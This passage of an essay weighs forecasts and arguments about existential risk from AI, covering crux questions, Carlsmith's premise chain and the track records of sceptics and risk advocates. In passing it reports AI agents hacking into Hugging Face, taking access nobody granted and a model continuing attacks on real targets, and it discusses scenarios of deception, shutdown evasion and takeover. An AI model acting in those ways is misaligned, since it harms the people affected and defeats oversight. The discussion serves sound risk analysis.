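| If testers find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |
| Chance that they find them | 15% | 31.5% | – |

To estimate how far apart the two will be after 2030, the organizers combined the two estimates in the last row by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2 per cent. The expected gap is then 0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2, or about 21.7 points, one point less than now. The logarithmic method gives a reduction of 1.2 points, about 5 per cent of the gap.

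Even that small reduction depends on giving weight to Blake's view. If we use Yael's own 31.5 per cent instead, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points. Blake's forecast barely changes whatever happens, and Yael, if she is consistent, can't expect to become less worried on average, because then she should lower her forecast today. The gap narrows only to the extent that Blake is right that the abilities are less likely, in which case 2030 will probably pass without them and Yael will become less worried.

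A sceptic who puts the risk at 0.1 per cent can't consistently expect more than a one-in-ten chance of ever raising that estimate to 1 per cent. The median sceptic would have made this tenfold increase if METR found the abilities, but thought there was only a 1 per cent chance that it would.

Several popular talking points turned out to be of no use as cruxes. Neither four peer-reviewed demonstrations of instrumental convergence nor strong American economic growth would have changed the median member's forecast in either group. For the concerned group, the most informative question that would be settled by 2030 was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Nate Soares, would halve their own estimates of the risk. If they did, the group's median would fall to 6 per cent. Most sceptics would ignore the result, so the question can be expected to push the groups further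 apart. The sceptics cared most about whether superforecasters would become more worried, which suggests that each group mainly trusted people like its own members.

The groups disagreed much less about the very long run. Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes from AI, including the loss of half the population and a collapse in human well-being:

| When the first such outcome happens | Concerned median | Sceptical median |
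|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

(The columns don't add up to 100 per cent because each row has its own median.) Both groups also thought it about 90 per cent likely that by 2100 AI would outperform people at more than 95 per cent of economically relevant mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450. Sceptics expected that robots would lag behind, that some important tasks would still need people, and that societies would choose not to use some of what they had built.

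Much of the dispute is therefore about timing, which matters because a danger that is centuries away leaves many generations to deal with it. Nobody has a track record of making forecasts as far ahead as the year 3023.

### *AI 2027* and the joint paper

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, led the writing of *AI 2027*, a scenario he published in April 2025 with Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Scott Alexander and others. In it, AI companies automate their own research, progress accelerates sharply and superintelligence soon follows. The scenario described what its authors considered the single most likely course of events. The most likely year can come well before the median forecast because some possible delays are very long.

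Narayanan and Kapoor published *AI as Normal Technology* the same month, and readers took the two works as opposites. The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought the writers together. In July, Carlini, Kapoor and Larsen attended a two-day workshop at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where they looked for questions about the next few years on which the two camps strongly disagreed. To their surprise, they found none. The workshop led to *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which Carlini, Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote together and Asterisk published in November 2025.

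Both camps think AI will behave like a normal technology until strong AGI arrives, and that strong AGI in the next decade would not be normal at all. They think AI could match the best humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, but at the end of 2029 might still fail to book a flight to Paris. They agree that alignment is unsolved and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. They also think a secret intelligence explosion, or any rapid improvement out of public view, would be dangerous and perhaps catastrophic. They want outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and more expertise in government.

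So the best-known sceptics of fast change accept much of step 3 of the risk argument, at least for today's systems. They still disagree with the *AI 2027* camp about whether other controls can compensate. Narayanan and Kapoor expect such controls to help manage AI's effects, whereas Kokotajlo, Lifland and Larsen expect them to fail as AI becomes increasingly superhuman.

They also disagree about how and when strong AGI could arrive. Narayanan and Kapoor don't think anyone can build it in a lab by making language models larger. They believe it will require a long period of interaction with the real world, which limits the speed of progress, and they expect people to outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years. Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035, two to four years later than their April estimates.

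It's encouraging that opponents can agree on so much policy. But if they expect the same things to happen until 2029, ordinary events before then will do little to show who is right. Rosenberg and colleagues had run into the same difficulty with their cruxes.

### New science before 2029

In Asterisk, all six writers predicted that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to discover new science independently, which already looks doubtful. Ten months after that prediction, an OpenAI model solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a million-dollar prize. In November 2026 a mathematician at Anthropic, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, then perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics.

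The six could defend the wording. Mathematicians don't need laboratories, and a computer can check their proofs, so success there doesn't show that AI can work out which experiments to run in biology. "Independently" is vague too, since a human took part in the work on the Riemann hypothesis. Still, few people who read the paper in November 2025 would have expected two Millennium problems to be solved within about a year. Both camps expected slower progress in mathematics than there was. The mistake counts slightly more against Narayanan and Kapoor, because the *AI 2027* authors had said they only barely agreed with this slower picture.

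### The record on capability

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. In 2022, superforecasters had given a 2.3 per cent chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Experts gave 8.6 per cent. AI reached that level in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome 3.7 times the probability that superforecasters had, though they too had thought it very unlikely. Across this question and three AI benchmarks, superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts gave them 24.6 per cent. Both groups overestimated progress on green hydrogen and on machines that capture carbon from the air.

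The writer Benjamin Todd scored a wider range of people in October 2026. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress most, and that AI experts had done better but were still too slow. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Anyone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 would have done well. These are some of the forecasts and results:

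| Forecast | Who made it | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI solves a problem like the Millennium ones in about 2054 | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers, December 2024 | September 2026 |
| AI does three-hour tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026 | Most people on a forecasting panel | April 2026 |
| AI scores 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard problems, by the end of 2026 | Todd | 94% by September 2026 |
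| The largest AI company earns $38 billion a year by September 2026 | *AI 2027* | Anthropic earned around $65 billion |
| AI has no large effect yet on GDP or employment | Most forecasters | Correct |

Todd reports that events have moved 70 to 90 per cent as fast as in *AI 2027*, which makes it one of the most accurate forecasts. At that pace, events the scenario placed at the end of 2027 would happen between spring 2028 and early 2029. Williams (2026) writes in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* that an earlier scenario, which Kokotajlo wrote in 2021, has also held up surprisingly well. By contrast, when the former Google chairman Eric Schmidt predicted in July 2025 that there would be great progress in mathematics, Marcus wrongly called it "pure fantasy". Pinker made the same kind of error about language models.

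Todd's headline is slightly overstated. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* examined a survey of forecasts for benchmark scores at the end of 2025. The median forecast for FrontierMath was 40 per cent, and the actual score was 40.7. Respondents were fairly close on most of the other benchmarks and missed by 20 points on one. So people who followed the field could predict a year ahead quite well, and the biggest errors came from forecasts over longer periods or of events without a smooth trend.

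Overconfidence was widespread. When Carlini asked people for ranges they were 90 per cent sure contained the right answer, they gave ranges so narrow that at most half could be right, whatever happened.

The sceptics' predictions have done best on the economy, where AI has had no large effect so far. This fits the slow diffusion that Narayanan and Kapoor expected. Their prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform people at forecasting is more in doubt. Alexander reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI already equals or beats the best humans on ordinary forecasting questions, some months earlier than the trend had suggested.

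### From capability to danger

Predicting an Olympiad gold medal concerns step 1 of the risk argument. Someone could be excellent at that and have no idea about the later steps, so being right about the Olympiad doesn't mean they are probably right about extinction.

The two groups in the adversarial collaboration agreed almost exactly on the chance of very capable AI by 2100, but their final forecasts of catastrophe still differed by a factor of more than 150. One question was whether, by 2030, AI would solve a Millennium problem, one of David Hilbert's unsolved problems from 1900, or the Collatz conjecture. The median sceptic gave this a 20 per cent chance and the median concerned participant 10 per cent. It happened in 2026, so the sceptics had the better forecast on this question. They had also said in advance that a yes would barely change their estimates of catastrophe, with a median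 of 0.12 per cent if AI succeeded and 0.10 per cent if it didn't. The concerned group's median would be 20 per cent if AI succeeded and 23.75 per cent if it didn't.

The Forecasting Research Institute also found only near-zero correlations between people's accuracy on the resolved tournament questions and their views on existential risk. That is a reason not to treat a good forecaster as an authority on existential risk, but the test was weak. It used only 38 questions, many on subjects such as energy and weapons, and it can't rule out that skill at forecasting AI in particular is informative.

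The sceptics' poor record of predicting AI capability should still count against their low estimates of risk, because many of them gave timing as a reason for those estimates. They gave a 12 per cent chance that the first very bad outcome from AI would come between 2100 and 2200. A sceptic who has learned that AI is developing much faster than expected should ask how much of that risk belongs in this century instead. If half of it does, the estimate for the years before 2100 would rise from 7.6 to 13.6 per cent. Williams, who is sympathetic to the sceptics, goes further and argues that in their strongest arguments they dispute the speed and scale of what is coming but leave its direction largely unchallenged.

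### Predictions about danger that can be scored

If a forecast of extinction comes true, nobody will be left to score it. But Rosenberg and colleagues also collected forecasts of smaller dangers with a deadline of 2030. The last two columns below compare the two groups' median forecasts. If the concerned group gave an event a 30 per cent chance and the sceptics gave it 5 per cent, its occurrence would favour the concerned group by 6 to 1.

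| Event by 2030 | Concerned | Sceptics | If it happens, favours the concerned by | If not, favours the sceptics by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can replicate, gain resources and evade shutdown | 25% | 1% | 25 to 1 | 1.3 to 1 |
| AI causes over 10,000 deaths or $10 billion of damage within three days | 17% | 3% | 5.7 to 1 | 1.2 to 1 |
| Developers disable an expensive AI system after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 to 1 | 1.4 to 1 |
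| A leading model deceives human experts over a sustained period | 15% | 5% | 3 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |
| Unasked, AI writes and releases software that is better than it is at writing AI | 10% | 2% | 5 to 1 | 1.1 to 1 |

If a few years pass and none of the five events happens, the evidence would favour the sceptics only modestly, by about 2.5 to 1 if we treat the events as independent. They aren't independent, because a world with one of them is more likely to have the others, so the true figure is lower. A single finding by METR would outweigh all of this evidence. The concerned group took a bigger risk of being wrong on each question, but never said any of the events was likely.

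Some answers will be hard to interpret. One sceptic pointed out that a model might only barely pass METR's test, and that a pass would probably lead people to strengthen their safeguards. Some of the concerned participants said they would be reassured if testers caught such abilities as early as 2030. The third question in the table already has a borderline case. Its list of power-seeking behaviour includes hacking, which the agents that broke into Hugging Face did, but the question also requires the developers to disable or destroy the system in response. The judges would have to decide whether stopping a test is enough.

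Economic growth would be even harder to use as a test of danger. The organizers asked participants how their worry about a catastrophe would change if the world economy grew by more than 15 per cent in one year before 2070. Ten said they would worry more, eight said less, and four said it would make no difference. Some took such growth as a sign that people had learned to control very powerful AI, and others as a sign that people had built something they would soon lose control of.

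AI may help researchers find better questions than these. Scoring a crux requires conditional questions, which ask how likely one event is if another happens, and Alexander says it isn't yet clear whether AI forecasters are as good at those. If they are, researchers could try out thousands of possible cruxes in the time 22 people took to consider 250. They would still have to ask sceptics and risk advocates how each answer would change their minds.

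## What a persuasive argument on either side would have to show

Pinker wanted Scott Alexander to estimate how likely each step toward extinction is. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) had already done this for a similar series of six premises about the world by 2070, giving each a probability that assumes all the earlier ones are true. Carlsmith's method is more useful than his overall estimate because it lets readers work out how much any single objection would change that estimate.

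### Six premises multiplied

| Short name | Premise | Probability | A reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | People can afford to build AI that makes plans, understands what power would do for it, and beats the best humans at work that brings power, such as science or strategy | 65% | AI may progress too slowly |
| Incentives | There are strong reasons to build it | 80% | Collections of narrow programs may do the same work |
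| Alignment difficulty | Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that will but still look attractive to use | 40% | Training and testing may remove most of the tendency |
| Damage | Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | Smaller incidents would put people on guard |
| Takeover | This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | A trillion dollars is only about six Hurricane Katrinas |
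| Catastrophe | That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | The machines might create a good future |

Carlsmith multiplies the probabilities of his six premises, 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, and gets about 5 per cent. In May 2022 he added a note that his estimate had risen above 10 per cent. The note gives only the new total, so readers can't tell which premises he had changed his mind about.

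He warns people not to lean on the figures. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the total ranged from about 1 to 40 per cent, and his central estimate moved between 1 and 10 depending on his mood. The numbers are still good enough to show what happens when somebody wins an argument. Suppose a sceptic persuades him that training gives developers more control than he thought, and he halves alignment difficulty. Suppose the sceptic then persuades him that governments would have time to react, and he halves takeover as well. Or suppose a risk advocate gets to him first and raises three of the figures:

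| Case | Feasibility | Incentives | Alignment difficulty | Damage | Takeover | Catastrophe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith in 2021 | 65% | 80% | 40% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 5.1% |
| Sceptic halves one premise | 65% | 80% | 20% | 65% | 40% | 95% | 2.6% |
| Sceptic halves two | 65% | 80% | 20% | 65% | 20% | 95% | 1.3% |
| Risk advocate raises three | 95% | 80% | 80% | 65% | 80% | 95% | 30% |

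Even a sceptic who wins two arguments this decisively leaves the risk at about one in 80. Showing that a premise is uncertain rarely brings the total close to zero, because Carlsmith already treats every premise as uncertain. The sceptics' median in the adversarial collaboration was 0.12 per cent. To reach that figure by disputing alignment difficulty alone, a sceptic would have to put its probability below 1 per cent, which means being more than 99 per cent sure that safe systems won't be much harder to build. Cutting the probabilities of alignment difficulty, damage and takeover to about 11, 19 and 11 per cent has nearly the same effect, and may be easier to defend.

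Smaller reductions in the estimated risk still matter for policy. A measure that removes a tenth of the risk is worth about a quarter as much at 1.3 per cent as at 5.1 per cent. At the lower estimate, someone might reasonably stop supporting a worldwide pause but still support compulsory reports of AI failures.

Risk advocates have the same difficulty in reverse. If feasibility and incentives were both certain, Carlsmith's overall estimate would be just under 10 per cent. Evidence from 2026 that AI is improving quickly can therefore only about double his original figure, unless it also changes beliefs about alignment or takeover. *The Problem*, a summary of the case for expecting extinction, avoids the question of feasibility by making the same conditional claim as Yudkowsky and Soares's book. In Carlsmith's scheme, the four remaining premises would have to average 84 per cent to make a catastrophe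 more likely than not, and almost 99 per cent to make it 95 per cent likely.

### Finding the disagreement

Soares did his own calculation in *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* and got 77 per cent. He used three premises, and Carlsmith's appendix has a three-premise version too, so it is possible to see where they part company:

| Premise | Carlsmith | Soares |
|---|---|---|
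| People can build such systems by 2070 | 65% | 85% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build | 35% | 95% |
| Misaligned ones cause an existential catastrophe | 20% | 95% |
| All three | 4.6% | 77% |

Soares's total risk estimate is about 17 times Carlsmith's. Their differences over timing contribute a factor of only 1.3, those over alignment a factor of 2.7, and those over what happens after misaligned systems are in use a factor of almost 5. Soares expects civilization to respond incompetently to warnings, and he thinks few systems will be dangerous enough to alarm everyone but still weak enough to correct. Another argument about how soon AGI will arrive would do little to narrow the disagreement. Evidence about how companies and governments respond to real incidents would narrow it more, and the break-ins of 2026 are beginning to provide some.

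The forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to estimate the probability of Carlsmith's premises one at a time, as Carlsmith describes in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) matched its own claims to Carlsmith's. It separately lists the precondition that some AI systems will know whether they are in training or in real use. Separating this claim is useful because researchers can test it on today's models without waiting for anything dangerous to happen.

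### How multiplying can mislead

In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver argued that Donald Trump had to survive six stages to become the Republican nominee, and that at even odds for each stage his chance was about 2 per cent. Trump won the nomination. A candidate who has survived three stages has shown that he is stronger than people thought, so his odds at the fourth are much better than even. Yudkowsky calls the mistake of ignoring this the multiple-stage fallacy.

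As with Pinker's six links, the result also depends on how finely someone divides the story. People hesitate to give any premise a probability above about 90 per cent. Six premises at 90 per cent each give an overall probability of 53 per cent, but dividing the same story into 20 premises at 90 per cent each lowers it to 12 per cent. Soares suspects that even his 77 per cent is too low for this reason.

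Carlsmith raises the problem himself. His three-premise version also gives about 5 per cent, which is mildly reassuring, although he admits he was already used to the six-premise version when he wrote it. He adds that a single overall guess has the opposite fault, since it can hide how many things need to happen.

Premises may depend on one another in ways that are hard to keep in mind. For example, alignment difficulty and takeover might each have a 40 per cent chance overall, but both might depend on how careless the leading companies are. Suppose each has a 70 per cent chance if the companies are careless and a 10 per cent chance if they are careful, and that the two cases are equally likely. The chance that alignment is difficult and a takeover happens is then (0.49 + 0.01) ÷ 2, or 25 per cent, whereas multiplying 40 per cent by 40 per cent gives 16. A forecaster who learned that alignment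 was difficult should therefore raise the chance of takeover from 40 to 62.5 per cent. In Carlsmith's chain, that change alone would lift the total from 5 to 8 per cent.

Dependence can also lower the risk. An event that does a trillion dollars of damage and makes takeover possible could make takeover less likely by frightening governments into doing what they had refused to do before. Carlsmith gives this some weight, but he doubts that countries would cooperate well.

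Disaster may also happen in a way that isn't on the list. Somebody might build a dangerous system out of curiosity, without a strong commercial incentive, or a system that doesn't fully meet Carlsmith's definition might still seek power. He adds a percentage point or two for such cases. He leaves out others, including AI that gives too much power to the wrong people, so his 5 per cent is not an estimate of all existential risk from AI.

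In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Lifland objects to how Carlsmith framed the question. Carlsmith's report lists what must go wrong for a catastrophe to occur. Lifland would rather ask what must go right for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is extremely unlikely. If that takes six separate successes, each 80 per cent likely, the chance of reaching it is only 26 per cent. Survival then looks improbable under the same assumptions about each step, and by the same multiplication, that sceptics use to argue catastrophe is unlikely.

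Carlsmith does include versions of his argument in positive terms, but they are the same premises with "won't" added, so they don't meet Lifland's objection. Each side could better check its estimates by writing out two chains of premises, one to disaster and one to safety, before attaching any numbers. The chances of lasting safety, of catastrophe and of neither having happened by 2070 must add up to 100 per cent. If they don't, there is a mistake that would not have shown up in a single chain.

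Two of Carlsmith's doubts apply to his whole argument. The future it describes seems very specific to him, and he suspects that such specific predictions are usually wrong. He also notices that most of the people he talks to about AI risk are friends and colleagues who already worry about it. He tried to account for both doubts in his estimates, but nobody has a formula for doing that.

### Who has to prove what

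The economist Tyler Cowen argued in *There Is No Turning Back on AI* (2023) that such exercises were the wrong response. He wrote that nobody foresaw the results of the printing press or fossil fuels at the start, and that nobody can foresee the results of AI. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario, including extinction, as fairly unlikely. He thought that people who argue themselves into fear of AI are misled by how easy destruction is to describe. He still supported work on alignment and had funded some of it.

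Alexander's reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, reduces this argument to the claim that because nobody has any idea what will happen, it will be fine. He imagines that astronomers see an alien starship a hundred miles long coming towards Earth. The aliens might be scientists, missionaries or traders who need uranium, and a clever person could list a hundred such possibilities. That doesn't mean there is a 1 per cent chance that they kill everyone, because there is no reason to think the hundred possibilities are equally likely.

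History doesn't settle the matter either. Someone who relies on a base rate has to explain why their set of cases is the right one. A sceptic can say that people have made about a hundred major inventions since they began farming and that none has killed everyone. Alexander answers with about a dozen cases in which a more intelligent human species replaced the one before it, and puts the rate at nearly 100 per cent. That figure is generous, since some early human species lived beside their successors for a very long time and nobody knows whether the successors killed them off. But he offers it to show how easy it is to pick a convenient set of cases.

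This is a good answer to the claim that uncertainty makes AI safe, but only a partial answer to Cowen, who also argued that standing still wasn't an option. He thought the long period of American dominance and slow technological change was ending whatever anyone decided, so refusing AI would bring the upheaval without the benefits. But that argument depends on a forecast. So does his belief that AI's good effects will considerably outweigh the bad, which he can't predict if nobody can predict the results of a radical technology.

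In his reply, Alexander says that someone who knows nothing about a statement should give it a probability of 50 per cent. Applied to extinction before 2050 and extinction after 2050, that rule gives 50 per cent for each and makes extinction certain, so neither side can get a probability from ignorance alone. Alexander recognises this and says that people have to work out an estimate, but he doesn't explain how he reached his own, which is 33 per cent. Cowen gave no figure, only "a distant possibility".

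A low estimate of existential risk is also a claim, and needs reasons as much as a high one does. The commenter who responded to Carlsmith in *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* pointed out that a 5 per cent risk by 2070 means about 95 per cent confidence that no such disaster will occur. The commenter thought this was an awful lot, though people are rightly more than 95 per cent confident that most particular disasters won't happen.

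### Cowen's missing model

*This GPT-4 answer speaks for itself* (Cowen, April 2023) describes looking for a refereed paper in a leading journal with a formal model showing that the risk from AGI is fairly high. Neither GPT-4 nor the experts Cowen asked could name one. He wondered why people who thought the whole future was at stake hadn't written one. If the top journals were unfair, he said, these people could post the paper online with the referees' reports. He added that "none of this means the claims about extreme risk are wrong".

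Cowen repeated his demand for a model of AI risk on the podcast *EconTalk*. He said that Covid and climate change both have models with data, which anyone can inspect and reject, but that for AI "there isn't a single model done". Cowen (2023), in *My Russ Roberts podcast on AI risk*, links the demand to politics. The episode's description says that people who worry about AI are too willing to give the state more power over a risk that is far from certain.

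In *Tyler Cowen's challenge to develop an 'actual mathematical model' for AI X-Risk*, people on a forum for risk advocates discussed what such a model would look like. One participant imagined asking, ten million years ago, for a model of the threat that the descendants of chimpanzees posed to ground sloths. There was no trend to extrapolate, and a sloth could have crushed a chimpanzee. Anyone who had guessed at the invention of weapons would have been telling a story, which Cowen wouldn't accept.

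Another participant thought that at least one part of the argument could be modelled. In the computer game Factorio, mining machines produce the materials for more mining machines, so their number grows exponentially until they cover all the ore. A compiler, a program that turns code into a form a computer can run, can also improve itself, but the gains soon run out. Both count as self-improvement, so a useful model would have to show which curve AI research follows, without also implying that an AI would have killed everyone in 1982. The participant offered $300 for such a model.

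One person built a simple simulation in which alignment improves at first, then collapses once the AI becomes better at deceiving people than people are at overseeing it. According to this person, Cowen agreed that it was cool but not evidence. That seems right, because the collapse follows from the assumption that deception overtakes oversight, which is the point in dispute.

Cowen is right that writing down assumptions makes them easier to attack, and Carlsmith's report had already done that two years before Cowen complained. But the report isn't the kind of model Cowen wanted, because its inputs are judgements and there is nothing to test them against. A formal paper could easily have the same weakness. Turner's theorem about keeping options open is fully formal, but Thorstad's Dreamland still raised doubts about whether the theorem describes real agents.

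Researchers could now produce something closer to what Cowen asked for by measuring how often testers catch deliberately hidden faults as the model under test becomes more capable than the systems checking it. They could fit a curve to the results from several generations of models, publish a prediction for the next one and see whether it holds. Carlsmith's figure for alignment difficulty should fall if the detection rate stayed high as the gap widened, and rise if the rate dropped steadily. This would cover only one premise, but it would give both sides a measurement they could check in place of a guess.

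### Williams and responsible scepticism

Scepticism looks different in late 2026 than it did when Cowen wrote. The philosopher Dan Williams defends what he calls "responsible AI scepticism". Sceptics of this kind accept that AI is improving quickly. They don't dismiss language models as fancy autocomplete, claim that progress is about to stall, or assume that the human mind does something no machine could copy.

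Williams doubts three claims that many people in AI safety share: that recursive self-improvement is at most a few years away, that it will quickly produce superintelligence, and that superintelligence will transform the world very soon after. He starts from the rule that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, and if true, these claims would mean the fastest change in history.

That rule gives a sceptic a reasonable starting point, but how much doubt remains depends on what has happened since. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis with AI's help would have sounded extraordinary in 2022. Each time such a thing happens, claims about the next step need less extraordinary evidence.

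Williams knows of no conclusive argument for scepticism. The reasons he knows of make the predictions less likely but don't rule them out, so he concludes that sceptics must accept that the other side could be right, and that this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. By the same standard, the computer scientist Newport claims too much in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* when he states flatly that Anthropic and OpenAI cannot create superintelligent AI. To defend that, he would need to show what prevents them from creating it, not just that they haven't done it yet.

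Williams finds the arguments about speed and scale the strongest. They suggest that self-improvement will be slower than predicted, superintelligence patchier and less powerful, and social change more gradual. He cites METR's finding that the length of software tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate has doubled about every seven months since 2019, but every three to four months since 2024. AI needs ten more doublings to complete tasks a thousand times as long, which would take about three years at the faster rate and nearly six at the slower one. A sceptic who proved that the slower rate was correct would have shown that AI will reach this point about three years later, but would not have challenged the direction of the trend.

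Three more years could matter a good deal, but only if researchers use them to work on alignment and governments use them to prepare. That would bear on two of Carlsmith's premises. Scale could matter even more, since a superintelligence whose abilities stay uneven might never be able to disempower anyone.

Williams is referring to the direction of AI's abilities and effects, which is different from the direction of the danger. Belrose and Pope argue that control will keep pace as systems grow stronger. If they are right, AI could become superhuman as fast as anyone predicts without making a takeover more likely, so their objection is about the direction of the danger. Williams also applies his definition of a responsible sceptic generously. He includes Pinker, whose guess that language models wouldn't learn to count trophies is just the kind of claim the definition excludes.

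The table below compares the main positions. The findings in its last column wouldn't prove anyone wrong, but each should produce a noticeable change in a holder's estimate:

| Position | Premise at issue | Best evidence | Weakest point | Finding that should change its holders' minds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence built with present methods means almost certain extinction (Yudkowsky, Soares, *The Problem*) | Developers can't choose an AI's goals and get only one try | Mythos 5 kept attacking when told its target was real, though it often called such attacks harmful | Surprising goals needn't be fatal ones | Testers keep finding hidden faults in models more capable than their tools |
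| The risk is substantial (Carlsmith, Hubinger, Alexander) | Every step is likely enough for the total to matter | Agents under test took access that nobody had granted | The probabilities are guesses | Capable agents hold valuable permissions for years without exceeding them |
| Build quickly (Andreessen, Huang) | AI won't act against its owners, and delay is costly | Earlier technologies made people healthier and richer | It assumes that people stay in control | An agent in ordinary use hides from its owners to avoid shutdown |
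| Present methods won't reach superintelligence (LeCun, Marcus, Newport) | Feasibility | Agents still failed at open-ended research in 2026 | Models have passed many of the limits that critics named | A model learns new kinds of work on the job as well as a person does |
| AI is a normal technology (Narayanan, Kapoor) | People can control AI without first aligning it | AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment | A few organizations could give a misaligned system enough power | An AI keeps money or computers after its operators try to take them back |
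| Ordinary engineering is enough (Belrose, Pope, Barnett and colleagues) | Developers will correct bad goals in time | Training finds networks that work, though bad ones are far more numerous | A model that conceals a fault can pass its tests | A hidden aim survives repeated attempts to remove it |
| The argument has logical gaps (Grace, Thorstad, Gallow) | Agents that find power useful will seek enough to take over | The 2026 incidents involved access that was easy to get | A gap in an argument doesn't show that the risk is small | Agents accept high costs and risks to gain power their task doesn't need |
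| The chain to extinction is too long (Pinker) | Every link has to hold | New knowledge needs slow experiments | It counts one AI making one attempt | AI makes discoveries in many fields with far fewer experiments than people need |
| Present harms come first (Gebru and colleagues, Richards and colleagues) | Talk of extinction takes attention from them | Legislatures and funders have limited time and money | Distraction doesn't make the risk smaller | Bills and grants on present harms increase along with the warnings |
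| Responsible scepticism (Williams) | Speed and scale | Earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to change how people live | Slower progress may lead to the same place | Several generations of AI in a row each arrive sooner and improve more than the last |
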